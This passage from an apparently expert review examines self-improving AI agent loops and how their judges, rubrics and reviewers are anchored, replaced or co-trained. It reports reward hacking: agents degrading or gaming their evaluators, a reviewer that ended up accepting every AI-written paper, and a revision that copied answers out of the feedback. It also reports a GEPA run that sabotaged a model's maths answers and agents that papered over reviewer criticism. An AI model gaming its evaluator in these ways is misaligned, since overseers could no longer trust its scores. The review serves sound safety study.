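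One version of the loop, Adaptive Focus, still uses labelled cases to choose parents, and every ten rounds a model decides whether the comparisons should emphasise accuracy, sound reasoning or overall quality. Another version, Soft Elo, chooses parents by their ratings from the comparisons, and changes those ratings less when the agent had low confidence in its recent answer. This adjustment is odd because the agent's confidence is separate from the judge's.

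The baseline was GEPA with its normal task scores. The tests covered five model set-ups on four tasks: answering questions from several documents, checking claims, following precise instructions and protecting private information. In the main result, the best of six validator versions matched or beat GEPA in all 20 combinations. Picking the best of six by test score could overstate how well the method works, because the top score may be partly due to luck.

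Used alone, Adaptive Focus beat GEPA in 17 of the 20 combinations, with an average lead of 3.2 points across all 20. Soft Elo alone won 12, tied one and lost seven, with an average lead of 0.6 points. The test sets had only 30 to 50 cases, so individual wins are weak evidence, but winning 17 of 20 is encouraging. Adaptive Focus needed about 1.7 times as many model calls as GEPA, and Soft Elo about 2.4 times as many. The researchers didn't give GEPA the extra calls.

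The method also may not have removed the task score. The main text says that the validator replaces the score at the gate, but an appendix places the validator after GEPA's own scored check, and a diagram there shows that a change must pass both. If the experiments ran that way, they usefully show that adding the validator to a scored check helps, but they don't show that the loop can work without labels.

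The results on code evolution support the same conclusion. When the loop had no task score for choosing parents, the validator beat the full-score baseline in four of ten comparisons. It succeeded most clearly on a circle-packing problem, when the loop kept the full score for choosing parents and added the validator at the gate. The experiments do support comparing programs over grading them, since a judge that compared pairs did better than one that graded each program alone in eight of the ten cases, with one tie.

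### Fitting a rubric to known outcomes

RubricForge uses labels to write the judge's instructions. Quinn and colleagues started with a general rubric, which a small frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B, used to judge whether an agent had completed a task. A model then revised the rubric based on the wrong verdicts and the true outcomes. The system kept the draft whose verdicts best matched a separate set of labels. The judge then used that rubric without access to outcomes.

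On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, a task succeeds only if the database ends in the correct state. Under the final rubric, the judge must check, among other things, that no tool returned an error and that the agent fulfilled the request. The test set had 62 attempts, and the baseline judge used the original rubric.

| | RubricForge | General rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Failures it passed, out of 52 | 6 | 9 |
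| Successes it rejected, out of 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 77.4% | 72.6% |

The difference in accuracy is not statistically significant. The researchers emphasise false passes, because a wrongly passed attempt can put a broken agent into service, and say that RubricForge makes about half as many as the general judge. But RubricForge made six and the general judge made nine, which is a third fewer and a difference of three attempts. In one of those three, the general judge accepted the agent's claim that a booking had succeeded, although the booking tool had reported that the payment didn't add up.

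Neither judge would make a good gate. Only two of the eight attempts that RubricForge passed were real successes, and a rule that rejected everything would have been 83.9% accurate. On shopping tasks, RubricForge passed 22 of 47 failures, and the general rubric passed 23.

Quinn and colleagues argue that a rubric based on real outcomes should resist drift, but they tested it only on attempts by agents that had not optimised against it. The rubric also gives credit for clear communication and confirmation from the user, which an agent could learn to imitate without completing more bookings.

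### A judge that audits itself

RecurSE trains the judge itself, without using labels in the reward. The judge explains its reasoning and marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. A copy of the same model then audits that judgement and scores it from 0 to 4, and this score is the reward. After each training step, the auditor receives the judge's new weights.

The format of the audit mattered. In an earlier design, the auditor also answered yes or no for each criterion. Its reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but the judge's accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 73.0%, because both roles had become more likely to say yes. With a single score from 0 to 4, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy from 72.4% to 78.7%. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues don't claim that this prevents every shortcut.

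The loop also needs a rule for when to stop. The researchers calculated a validity score on the 100 prompts with human-checked labels:

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3

where A is the judge's accuracy and e is the average error of the audit scores as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training depends on the difference between two audit scores, and both can be wrong. V peaked near step 130 of 200. The next table shows what happened to a model with 9 billion parameters.

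| Test | Start | Chosen checkpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 prompts, hard criteria | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| The same prompts, all criteria | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| Medical replies | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Choosing the better of two responses | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries, correlation with people | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Selecting a checkpoint by the first row alone would have meant training to the end, which would have produced a worse judge on everything else. The 12.9-point gain in that row is also overstated, because the same prompts were used to help choose the checkpoint. The last four rows are fairer tests, and their gains are modest but consistent. A model with 27 billion parameters also improved on all four and lost little by training to the end, so the risk of training too long may depend on the model.

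The study also tried majority agreement as the reward, with no audit. Accuracy on the hard criteria rose from 60.8% to 65.3% and then fell to 56.5%. Agreement was therefore a poor reward for the task the judge was being trained on, although the correlation on summaries ended slightly higher than it began.

The judge scored 73.7% on the hard criteria when the auditor improved along with it, and 62.7% when the auditor stayed frozen at its starting version. A stronger fixed auditor, with 27 billion parameters, brought the judge to 73.1%, so a fixed auditor can do about as well as one that improves. The judge with the larger auditor did better than the self-auditing judge on summaries and on choosing between responses, and worse on medical replies.

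## Evaluators that are improved during the search

RecurSE improved its judge while no agent was trying to score well with it. A long self-improvement loop may have to improve its judge during the search, because a fixed judge can stop being useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports a loop in which a fixed AI reviewer scored papers by an evolving AI writer. By the end, the reviewer was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish a better writer from a worse one.

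If the judge can change freely, its scores from different rounds can't be compared, just as a 70% acceptance rate from a lenient reviewer can't be compared with 50% from a strict one. Small changes in each round can also add up and move the judge away from what people wanted.

### Replacing the judge at fixed points

Iacob and colleagues allow the judge to change only at certain moments, and only if the new version does better on human labels. Their system is based on Hyperagents. Each version in the archive is a program that contains a writer, a reviewer and a meta agent that can edit all three.

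The search is divided into epochs. At the start of each epoch, the system freezes a copy of one reviewer, and this copy scores every writer until the epoch ends. The meta agents continue to edit the reviewers in their own programs, but these edits only produce challengers and don't affect any writer's score yet.

An epoch can end only at a checkpoint. The number of evaluations between checkpoints doubles each time, so the last one in a full run comes after 8,192 of the 12,288 evaluations. At each checkpoint, the system compares the frozen reviewer with the challengers on an anchor, which here consists of 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted by people and half rejected. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5% point of a Beta distribution with parameters

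1 + right answers and 1 + wrong answers

A reviewer that got 8 of 10 papers right has an estimate of 0.53, while one that got 80 of 100 right has 0.73. The lower estimate for the smaller sample makes it harder for a challenger to win through a few lucky answers. A challenger replaces the current reviewer only if its estimate is strictly higher.

After replacing a reviewer, the system erases every score the old reviewer gave. Suppose the old reviewer accepted 80 of 100 papers by writer A, and the new one accepts 6 of 20. Pooling these results would give A an acceptance rate of 72% and keep it ahead of a newer writer B with 10 acceptances out of 20, although the current reviewer accepts B's papers more often. The system keeps the reviewers' results on the anchor because they depend only on human decisions. It rescores old writers only when the search returns to them, because retesting them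 all at once would take a lot of compute.

Erasure clearly changes which agents the search favours. The correlation between the rankings before and after a replacement stayed at or above 0.90 without erasure, but settled well below 1 with it. The evidence that erasure leads to better agents is weaker. In a test on paper review, the final reviewers had anchor accuracies of 95.0% with erasure and 92.9% without it, each with a margin of about 10 points.

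### What the replacement rule guarantees

Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the anchor task. If every estimate at a checkpoint is within η of the true score, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

The formula doubles η because the two estimates can be wrong in opposite directions. With η = 0.03, a reviewer with a true score of 0.80 might have an estimate of 0.77, and a challenger with a true score of 0.75 might have an estimate of 0.78. The challenger would win, and the loss of 0.05 would be within the 0.06 that the formula allows.

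This guarantee is modest. It applies to each replacement separately, so five replacements could in principle lose 10η. η also has to cover the largest error in any challenger's estimate, and a large error is more likely when there are more challengers. With 80 right answers out of 100, the cautious estimate is about 0.07 below the observed accuracy. If the observed accuracy equalled the true accuracy, η would have to be at least 0.07, and the formula would allow a loss of 0.14. The practical risk is smaller, because two reviewers with similar results on the same number of papers have nearly the same amount deducted from their observed accuracy.

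If the system could measure Q exactly, η would be zero and every replacement would be a real improvement on the anchor. Even then, the guarantee wouldn't cover papers unlike those in the anchor.

### Better papers, or papers that AI reviewers like?

Iacob and colleagues tested the writers by having each one produce 100 papers and showing the papers to four AI reviewers. The fixed-evaluator writer came from a search in which the evaluator never changed. The table gives the share of papers that each reviewer accepted.

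| Reviewer | Fixed-evaluator writer | Co-evolved writer, similar search cost | Best co-evolved writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the co-evolving search | 10% | 29% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 38.8% | 40.5% |

Finding the best writer took 221.8 million tokens of search, compared with 42.5 million for the fixed-evaluator writer. The writer in the middle column is the fairer comparison because finding it took 44.6 million tokens, though the extra search for the best writer added less than two points.

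Two of the four reviewers came from the searches under comparison, which could have biased the result. Without those two reviewers, the two co-evolved writers each average 22.5% and the fixed-evaluator writer averages 6.5%, so the lead doesn't depend on a reviewer that evolved alongside the winning writer. The remaining lead relies heavily on the Hyperagents reviewer, because Sakana AI's reviewer accepted almost nothing.

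It is unclear whether the AI-written papers are any good. The best writer's acceptance rate ranges from 5% to 86% depending on the reviewer, and no human reviewed the papers. The writers worked from the titles and abstracts of real papers, and the starting writer was a single call to a language model with no tools for running experiments. Unless a later version acquired such tools, any results beyond those in the abstracts were presumably invented. Human labels constrained the reviewer's judgement only on human-written papers.

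### Proofs and a robot in a corner

Proof grading is a stronger test of the evaluator because people graded the proofs in the test set. The co-evolved grader was more accurate than both ProofAutoGrader, which uses a hand-written prompt, and the best grader from the fixed-evaluator search. The search that produced it used about a third as many tokens as the fixed-evaluator search.

The evaluator's gains came from two changes to its instructions. The first required it to list the key steps in the marking guidelines, check whether the proof established each one, and be strict about large unproved claims. The second required it to give credit for valid proofs that took a different route from the reference solution or cited standard results briefly, which brought its grading closer to that of human graders.

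The benefit to the proof-writing agents is less certain. Three AI graders scored the best co-evolved prover at 4.33 out of 7 on 20 olympiad problems, compared with 3.73 for the fixed-evaluator prover and 4.07 for a human-designed pipeline. Excluding the co-evolved grader, the scores are 4.03, 3.60 and 4.08. The co-evolved prover also earned full marks on fewer proofs than the human-designed pipeline (48% against 55%).

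Another experiment, with a cheaper model, tried to separate the effects of the method's parts. The full system's grader agreed with the human grade on 67.3% of 548 proofs. A control that could edit both the prover and the grader, but kept the same evaluator throughout the search, reached 65.7%. A version that replaced the evaluator but lacked the adversarial pool, an addition described below, reached only 58.8%. The uncertainty is large because the proofs come from just 20 problems, but these results give no sign that replacing the evaluator is enough by itself to improve graders.

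The robot experiment changed the evaluation without a learned evaluator. The agents wrote reward functions for the robot task from Hyperagents, which used walking during the search and jumping in the final test. In one set of runs, the researchers added harder walking tests on a fixed schedule. After 20 evaluations, some robots met two slabs that formed a corner in their path. After 50, there were also wider slabs, which were harder to get around. The robot had no sensor for the slabs, so it had to respond using only the state of its own body.

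This curriculum raised the score on the jumping test from 0.306 to 0.365, and all five of its runs produced jumping, compared with three of five without it. The score is the greatest height of the torso in metres, and a reward function that fails to load counts as zero, so part of the difference could come from broken code. If the curriculum had no effect, there would still be a 22% chance that the eight runs that produced jumping included all five curriculum runs. The result makes a test that changes during the search look promising, but people planned every change in advance.

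### Replaying the papers the old reviewer accepted

Anchoring a reviewer to human papers can't show whether it is too easy on AI-written ones. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted 45% of the human papers in the test set but 64% to 86% of the AI-written papers, depending on the writer.

Iacob and colleagues used the reviewer's own record to correct this. When a new reviewer takes over, the AI-written papers that the old one accepted go into an adversarial pool. In the next epoch, challengers earn credit for rejecting them:

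Q = ½ × share of accepted human papers that it accepts + ¼ × share of rejected human papers that it rejects + ¼ × share of the pool that it rejects

The published accuracies and acceptance rates show the effect of this. Before the pool took effect, one leading reviewer accepted 38 of the 50 human papers that people had accepted and 4 of the 50 that people had rejected. The reviewer that won with the pool accepted 31 and 1 of the same papers, respectively. On the human papers alone, the formula gives the earlier reviewer 0.61 and the later one 0.555, so the later one wins if its rejection rate on the pool is more than 22 percentage points higher.

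The winning reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of those by the co-evolved writers, so the difference in leniency had nearly disappeared. Its instructions require a clear contribution, sound methods and claims that the evidence supports, and warn against being swayed by fluent writing. An ancestor had acquired this wording early in the run, and the pool favoured the lineage that carried it.

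Nobody checked whether the papers in the pool deserved rejection. The formula counts every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted as a mistake, which is reasonable if the AI writers invent their results but unfair to a good paper. Equal acceptance rates also don't prove that the reviewer is equally accurate on AI-written and human papers. If the AI-written papers are much worse, a 30% acceptance rate is still far too high for them. After the correction, the reviewer also rejected seven more of the good human papers.

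### When the anchor doesn't match the work

In the coding version of the system, tests show which of the agents' code changes work, so it is possible to check directly whether doing better on the anchor makes a reviewer better during the search. The anchor consisted of working and failing changes written by other models. The first six reviewers accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing changes they judged during the search, and Iacob and colleagues say these reviewers gave the search almost no signal. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing changes, but also only 35% of working ones.

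The search produced its best coder before that last reviewer took over. That coder solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), while the fixed-evaluator coder solved 21 (75.0%). The reviewers' verdicts can hardly explain the difference, though their comments might have helped the coder revise its work.

Expanding the anchor would address part of this problem. Before each checkpoint, people could label a sample of the agents' current output, including kinds that didn't exist when the search began. This would take them some time, but far less than judging every version.

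### Training the judge and the agent together

Other systems update the evaluator almost continuously by training model weights. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to answer medical questions and a second, built on the same base model, to write rubrics for the answers. At every step, a third model scored several answers with several rubrics. The answering model's reward was its average score. The rubric writer was rewarded for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart, covered varied criteria, resembled a reference rubric, and helped the answering model revise its answers.

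A rubric can spread scores apart without measuring quality, for example by counting bullet points. The reference rubrics serve as the anchor to prevent this. The researchers also tried a version without them, which used the rubric writer's own rubrics to measure whether revision had helped.

| Version of a 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench, the training benchmark | Another medical benchmark | Following instructions |
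|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| After initial training on sample answers | 23.8 | 45.7 | 38.8 |
| Then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Then co-trained rubrics, no reference | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Then co-trained rubrics with reference | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |

The first two score columns give the percentage of available points, and the last gives the percentage of instructions that the model followed completely. Co-training without reference rubrics produced most of the gain on HealthBench, but the model lost four more points on each of the other two benchmarks. Much of its total loss from the original model on those two had already occurred in the initial training. Fixed reference rubrics did about as badly on the same two benchmarks, so human-written criteria weren't enough by themselves. Only the combination of changing rubrics and a reference improved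 all three scores.

These results come from single runs, and the same model acted as judge during training and in the medical tests. Ding and colleagues warn that training both parts from the same base model could amplify biases they share.

*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for judging them. The system, SCORE, rewards the model's choice of criteria when several reports written under them reach similar conclusions. This encourages criteria that produce repeatable results, but the reports could all make the same mistake, so a fixed controller outside the training limits which criteria the model may choose.

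Overall scores rose by 2.5 to 5.0 points out of 100 in four set-ups. But in three of them, DPO, a standard method of training on preferences, came within about half a point of SCORE. SCORE's advantage was clearer in the share of valid citations, which was higher than DPO's in all four.

The evaluator could also exploit its own reward. When the researchers froze the report writer and trained only the evaluator, it learned to choose superficial criteria that produced uniform text and discouraged citations. The full system was also sensitive to the number of reports per question used in training. Three brought no meaningful gain, eight worked, and ten made the model collapse. Zhu and colleagues suggest that with ten reports the two roles changed so fast that each amplified the other's drift.

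### Should an agent be able to change its evaluator?

The argument for improving the evaluator during the search is that better agents make subtler mistakes. A weak agent may leave half a spreadsheet empty, while a stronger one fills every cell but gets one formula wrong. *DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) revises the instructions of a task agent and its grader in alternate rounds, without using reference answers to guide the revisions. The researchers report that the task agent did better than those from two rival methods, even when the rivals used the benchmarks' own evaluators. The system chose its final versions using a separate set of labelled cases, but the results were similar without that step.

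One argument against changing the evaluator during a search is that it makes scores harder to compare. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for self-improving agents on business tasks, uses an AI agent to organise the tests and pass the outputs to fixed graders. It keeps the organiser's model, instructions and rules the same for every agent it compares, because a mix-up over files could look like a difference in ability. Erasing old scores solves the comparison problem within a search, but comparing two searches still requires a shared evaluator that neither search changed.

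The stronger objection is that an agent with influence over its evaluator can raise its score by making the evaluator worse. Suppose a customer-service agent and its rubric are revised together, and the rubric drops the requirement to give the right reason for a high bill. The agent's score goes up, just as it would if its answers had improved. *DecoEvo* (2026) therefore never uses the task agent's overall score to decide whether its rubric writer has improved, and it uses separate held-out sets to decide whether to accept changes to the agent and the rubric writer. *VST* (2026), a system that looks for profitable trading signals, applies changes to its evaluators only after the decision they might have affected. *EvoRubric* (2026) keeps the basic criteria and the model that applies them fixed, and allows the search only to add criteria.

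The Red Queen system doesn't settle the dispute, because its agents can propose a new evaluator but can't change the one in use, the human labels or the rule for replacing evaluators. Its results therefore support editable evaluators only when the agents can't change how the evaluator is chosen.

Under that arrangement, a reviewer could still come to favour a phrase that its own program's writer uses often, because the two develop together. In the runs with GPT-5.5, between 59% and 90% of accepted changes were to code that several roles share. If human papers rarely contain the phrase, the reviewer would score just as well on the anchor and could still be promoted. The adversarial pool would penalise this only after the reviewer had been replaced. There is no evidence that this happened, but a company could guard against it by drawing challengers only from programs whose writers are not competing.

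## What the agent is told about its failures

An agent that can't modify its evaluator still learns something about it from every result. A self-improvement loop uses measurements both to decide which changes the gate keeps and to inform the proposer's next change. The gate needs a reliable comparison between versions, while the proposer needs to know what went wrong, so the two can work from very different amounts of information.

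Suppose a program that reviews papers has just judged 100 of them. If the gate returns only "accepted" or "rejected", that result carries at most one bit of information. The program's accuracy has 101 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 101, or 6.7 bits. A list of which answers were right carries up to 100 bits. Because each answer is yes or no, the list also reveals the conference's decision on every paper. Written criticism can add reasons, and a full record adds everything the program read, wrote and did.

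Very little feedback is sometimes enough. Autoresearch needs only a single score, and Park and Choi's agent won almost as many sign-ups when it was told only whether the gate had accepted each change as it did with more feedback. But their pages had obvious faults, and an agent may need more feedback to find obscure ones.

### Rewriting prompts from written criticism

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) observe in *GEPA* that a score discards most of what a test reveals. When a program fails to compile, for example, the evaluator has the compiler's error message before it reduces the failure to a zero. The GEPA loop, to which Liu, Wang and colleagues later added their pairwise validator, passes such text on.

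The method works on systems that call a language model several times with different prompts. It divides the training cases into a feedback set and a selection set. In each round, it runs an existing version of the system on a few feedback cases, and the evaluator returns a score and, where possible, a written explanation. A language model reads one of the prompts, the record of the run and the evaluator's explanation, identifies what went wrong, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version scores higher on the same cases, it enters the archive and runs on the whole selection set.

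To choose a parent, GEPA finds the versions with the best score on each selection case, drops any that another version outclasses across all the cases, and picks one of the rest with probability proportional to the number of cases on which it leads. A version with a poor average can therefore survive if it solves a case the others can't.

The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method that trains the model's weights on scores alone.

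| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Protecting private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

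GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored runs on a single case) per task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The "up to 35x fewer" in the GEPA abstract covers only the rollouts GEPA needed to reach its best prompt. Over the full budgets, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer. Most of its rollouts went to choosing between prompts on the selection set, which supplies scores but no criticism. It needed only 79 to 737 rollouts with feedback to reach its best prompts.

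GEPA rewrites prompts while GRPO trains weights, so the difference between their results can't be attributed only to using written feedback instead of numerical scores. GEPA's gains also depend on which earlier prompt it chooses to rewrite. When it always rewrote the best one so far, its average gain on the first four tasks fell from 12.4 points to about 6, still more than GRPO's 2.3 on the same tasks. With GPT-4.1 Mini, TextGrad, an older method that also uses written criticism, gained 6.1 points across the six tasks, half of GEPA's 12.2.

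The biggest gain came on answering questions that draw on several documents, where the starting prompt lacked guidance the model needed. The system searches twice, and the original prompt for the second search contained only a request for a query. GEPA's version adds that the first search often covers only one part of the question, with an instruction to look for the missing part instead of rephrasing the question.

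### Giving the proposer the whole record

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lets the proposer read the full record of every harness the loop has tried. A harness is another name for the scaffold, the code around a fixed model. Each harness has a folder containing its source code, its scores, and traces of the prompts, tool calls and outputs from every run. In the largest setting, one evaluation produces up to 10 million tokens of this material, against at most about 26,000 for the earlier methods in the paper's comparison.

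No model can read that much at once, so the proposer, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, searches the folders with ordinary commands. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round. The loop has no rule for which earlier harness to build on, so the proposer can choose any of them.

The researchers varied what the proposer saw in a text-classification task to find out which information helped. All three versions could read earlier code and scores.

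| What the proposer also saw | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Summaries written by a language model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

These scores come from the cases that guided the search, so luck inflates the best ones, but luck can't easily explain a 15-point gap between medians. The summaries didn't help, perhaps because they left out details needed for a diagnosis. In the same set-up, GEPA's best harness scored 40.2%, below the 44.2% scored by the best of an equal number of independent attempts. The comparison is a little unfair to GEPA, which was built to improve prompts but here had to produce whole programs. The methods also had the same number of evaluations but different amounts of material to read.

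On test cases, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best human-designed one. More than two-thirds of that lead comes from one of the three data sets, where the task is to name the criminal charge that fits a case description (45% against 29%). The chosen harness did slightly worse on another, where the task is to identify which molecules react to make a given product. On nine data sets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1% against 70.2%.

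The researchers also used the loop to write a harness that helps models solve olympiad mathematics problems by looking up solved ones. Over five models and 200 new problems, the harness raised accuracy by 4.7 points from 34.1%. An ordinary keyword search over the same solved problems raised it by 3.4 points. The paper calls all five models held-out, although one of them had guided the search for the harness.

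Meta-Harness, like autoresearch, relies on a proposer that improves something other than itself. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) notes this reliance on an outside model and reports that a trained 8-billion-parameter model that edits its own harness achieved comparable results on the text-classification task.

### Do edits fix the failures that prompted them?

A rising score doesn't prove that feedback guided the changes, since a gate could also get there by keeping the lucky ones among many undirected edits. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, found a way to test this in the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The DGM usually picks at random which of the parent's failures to show the model that proposes a change. If the choice of failure shapes the edit, the child should fix that failure more often than the parent's other failures:

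directedness = result on the failure shown − average result on the parent's other failures

where a result is 1 if the child succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

In 12 of 145 edits (8.3%), the child fixed the failure shown. It fixed 11.6% of the other failures. The difference could easily be chance, but the test would probably have detected an advantage of 8 percentage points or more for the failure shown. The feedback may still have been useful, because the DGM's prompt asks for a general improvement, and an edit that helps equally with every failure has a directedness of zero. Early in one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let the agent edit a range of lines.

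A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Rong He simulated that run with edits whose average effect was zero, and the median best score was 51%, compared with 50% in the real run. The spread of those effects came from the run's own logs, so the simulation shows only that selection among undirected edits could have produced the result. Better agents didn't write better edits either, although the unimproved starting agent produced fewer working children as the search went on.

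Feedback can steer revisions more strongly when the editor sees the failed question and its answer. In a controlled experiment, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its own instructions after seeing one such failure. It then got that question right 52% of the time and its other failed questions 27% of the time. But its score over all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, because a typical revision fixed about 10 failures and broke 44 correct answers. Much of the drop came from rewriting the line that controlled the length and format of answers. The few revisions the model wrote without seeing any failure lowered the score even more, by about 35 points.

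The model could also misinterpret the information it was given. One set of instructions contained a planted rule to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the scoring program required "5". In six of 12 diagnoses, the model attributed the error to not following the rule, although it had followed it. None of the 12 revisions solved the problem, and two made the rule stricter.

A second experiment prevented the editor from changing the format instructions and measured accuracy on new questions. It added another small model, Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answers questions about a shop by writing short programs. Half of the trials began with planted errors in the instructions or the agent's code. The table shows how often the revision fixed a target question, followed by the change in accuracy on new questions in percentage points.

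| Failure shown, and what the editor could change | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, everything | 60%, +1.3 | 28%, +2.1 | 15%, +4.4 |
| An unrelated failure, everything | 26%, +1.0 | 26%, +2.2 | 6%, +5.1 |
| The target, relevant part only | 69%, +1.8 | 35%, −0.4 | 56%, +11.2 |
| An unrelated failure, relevant part only | 31%, +1.9 | 29%, +2.1 | 17%, +6.6 |

Relevant feedback more than doubled Qwen's chance of fixing the target but made almost no difference on new questions. It did help the shop agent on new questions, but only when the experiment also told the editor which part of the code to change. Knowing where to edit sometimes mattered more than seeing the right failure. After feedback about an unrelated failure, Qwen fixed 65% of the new questions spoiled by a planted rounding rule if it could change only the arithmetic section, but 8% if it could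 rewrite everything.

GEPA and two simpler loops with similar budgets gained 13 to 15 points when the instructions contained the rounding rule. With clean instructions, none changed accuracy by more than 0.6 points. Feedback seems to help when many failures share one cause that the editor can fix, which would also explain GEPA's success with the incomplete search prompt. A stronger editor than a 4-billion-parameter model might find causes that these loops missed. Still, Rong He cites work by Melcer and colleagues in which prompt optimisation did about as well with deliberately wrong labels, so improvement after feedback is weak evidence that the feedback was good.

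### Feedback before the evaluation

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie and colleagues give the meta agent in Hyperagents a forecast before the system spends anything on testing a change. A language model reads the proposed edit, the parent's results and the archive, and predicts the outcome of each task. The meta agent gets one chance to revise the edit if

predicted score − usual forecasting error < parent's score

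The system then tests the child regardless of the forecast, which serves only as information. Every five rounds, the meta agent also edits the forecaster, and the new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five changes better.

In one paper-review run, the meta agent proposed cleaning up a formatting error in the papers' text. The forecaster predicted that this would leave most reviews unchanged. The meta agent then looked through the saved papers, found stray prompt templates and examples in the text, and extended the clean-up to remove them.

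The researchers measured the best score so far, averaged over 40 rounds, which rewards early progress. With forecasts, the median over five runs was 5.9% higher than for Hyperagents on paper review and 3.9% higher on the combined paper and robot score. On 100 held-out proofs, graders from runs that began with a forecaster trained on papers and robots were 8 points more accurate than graders from Hyperagents and 4 points more accurate than graders from runs with a new forecaster. The forecasts made the runs about 40% to 50% more expensive, but the system with forecasts still led when both systems had the same number of tokens. The study has no held-out results for paper review or robotics.

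It is also unclear how much the forecasts contributed, because the meta agent in Hyperagents had no chance to revise its edits. The coding experiments included a version that revised every edit without a forecast, and this alone produced about half of the improvement over Hyperagents. The interval for the remaining difference easily includes zero. The experiments on papers, robots and proofs have no such control.

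### Good criticism that changed little

Research agents can receive accurate criticism and still carry on as before. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

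The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had instructions to send their drafts to AI reviewers as they worked. Over dozens of rounds, these reviews never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that, though each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent. The human authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

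Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software ended in much the same way, so the outcome is less likely to be a quirk of one system.

The agents saw the AI reviews, but the reviews didn't determine which drafts were kept, so an agent could respond to "your data set is too small" by adding a sentence admitting it. Requiring drafts to pass review would have blocked these, but every draft would have failed, leaving none to keep. The agents needed a better idea of what to try, and a more detailed review might not have given them one.

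### What detailed feedback gives away

The details that help a proposer find a fault can also help it find out what the evaluator rewards. In Rong He's first experiment, one revision copied the correct answer from the feedback into the instructions. Agrawal and colleagues set GEPA to lower a model's score on competition mathematics without changing the stated task. GEPA added trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile, which led GPT-5 Mini to end most responses with the words "final answer" instead of an answer, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. A loop that can find such a flaw in the model doing the task might also find one in the model judging the answers.

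Lee and colleagues point out that overfitting in code is easy to inspect, since anyone who reads a harness can spot a table of hard-coded answers. Reading the harness works less well for catching wording that happens to raise a judge's score, like the stock terms in Wahi's contract reviews.

The content of the feedback therefore matters. If a booking failed because the payment didn't add up, an agent that acts on this will make better bookings. But an agent that loses a point because its reply lacked a phrase the judge wanted has mainly learned about the judge. An AI judge's written reasons usually mix feedback about the task with feedback about the judge's own preferences.

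One precaution is to give the proposer details on some cases and only scores on the rest, as GEPA does with its feedback and selection sets. *HERO* (2026), which reuses Meta-Harness to generate programs, keeps the evaluation examples and reference labels from the proposer. Withholding details stops the proposer from memorising the withheld cases. But if the same judge writes the criticism and scores the selection cases, this precaution can't reveal the judge's weaknesses, and neither can a held-out test scored by that judge.

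A loop can avoid this by using different evaluators for the two jobs. In customer service, an AI judge could explain each poor answer to the proposer in full detail, while the gate counts how many customers write again about the same problem and returns only "accepted" or "rejected". The agent might still learn to score well with the judge, but that wouldn't get a change accepted. However, the agent would learn more slowly about whatever the gate measures and the judge doesn't. None of these studies measured reward hacking at different levels of feedback detail, so nobody yet knows how much detail is safe to give.

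## Deciding whether a gain is real and when to stop

A self-improvement loop eventually produces a version with a higher score, whatever feedback it uses, and somebody has to decide whether to deploy that version. The score from the search is poor evidence that the version is better, because the loop selected it for that score. Better evidence comes from new cases, fair comparisons and measurements that the search did not use.

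### Three separate sets of cases

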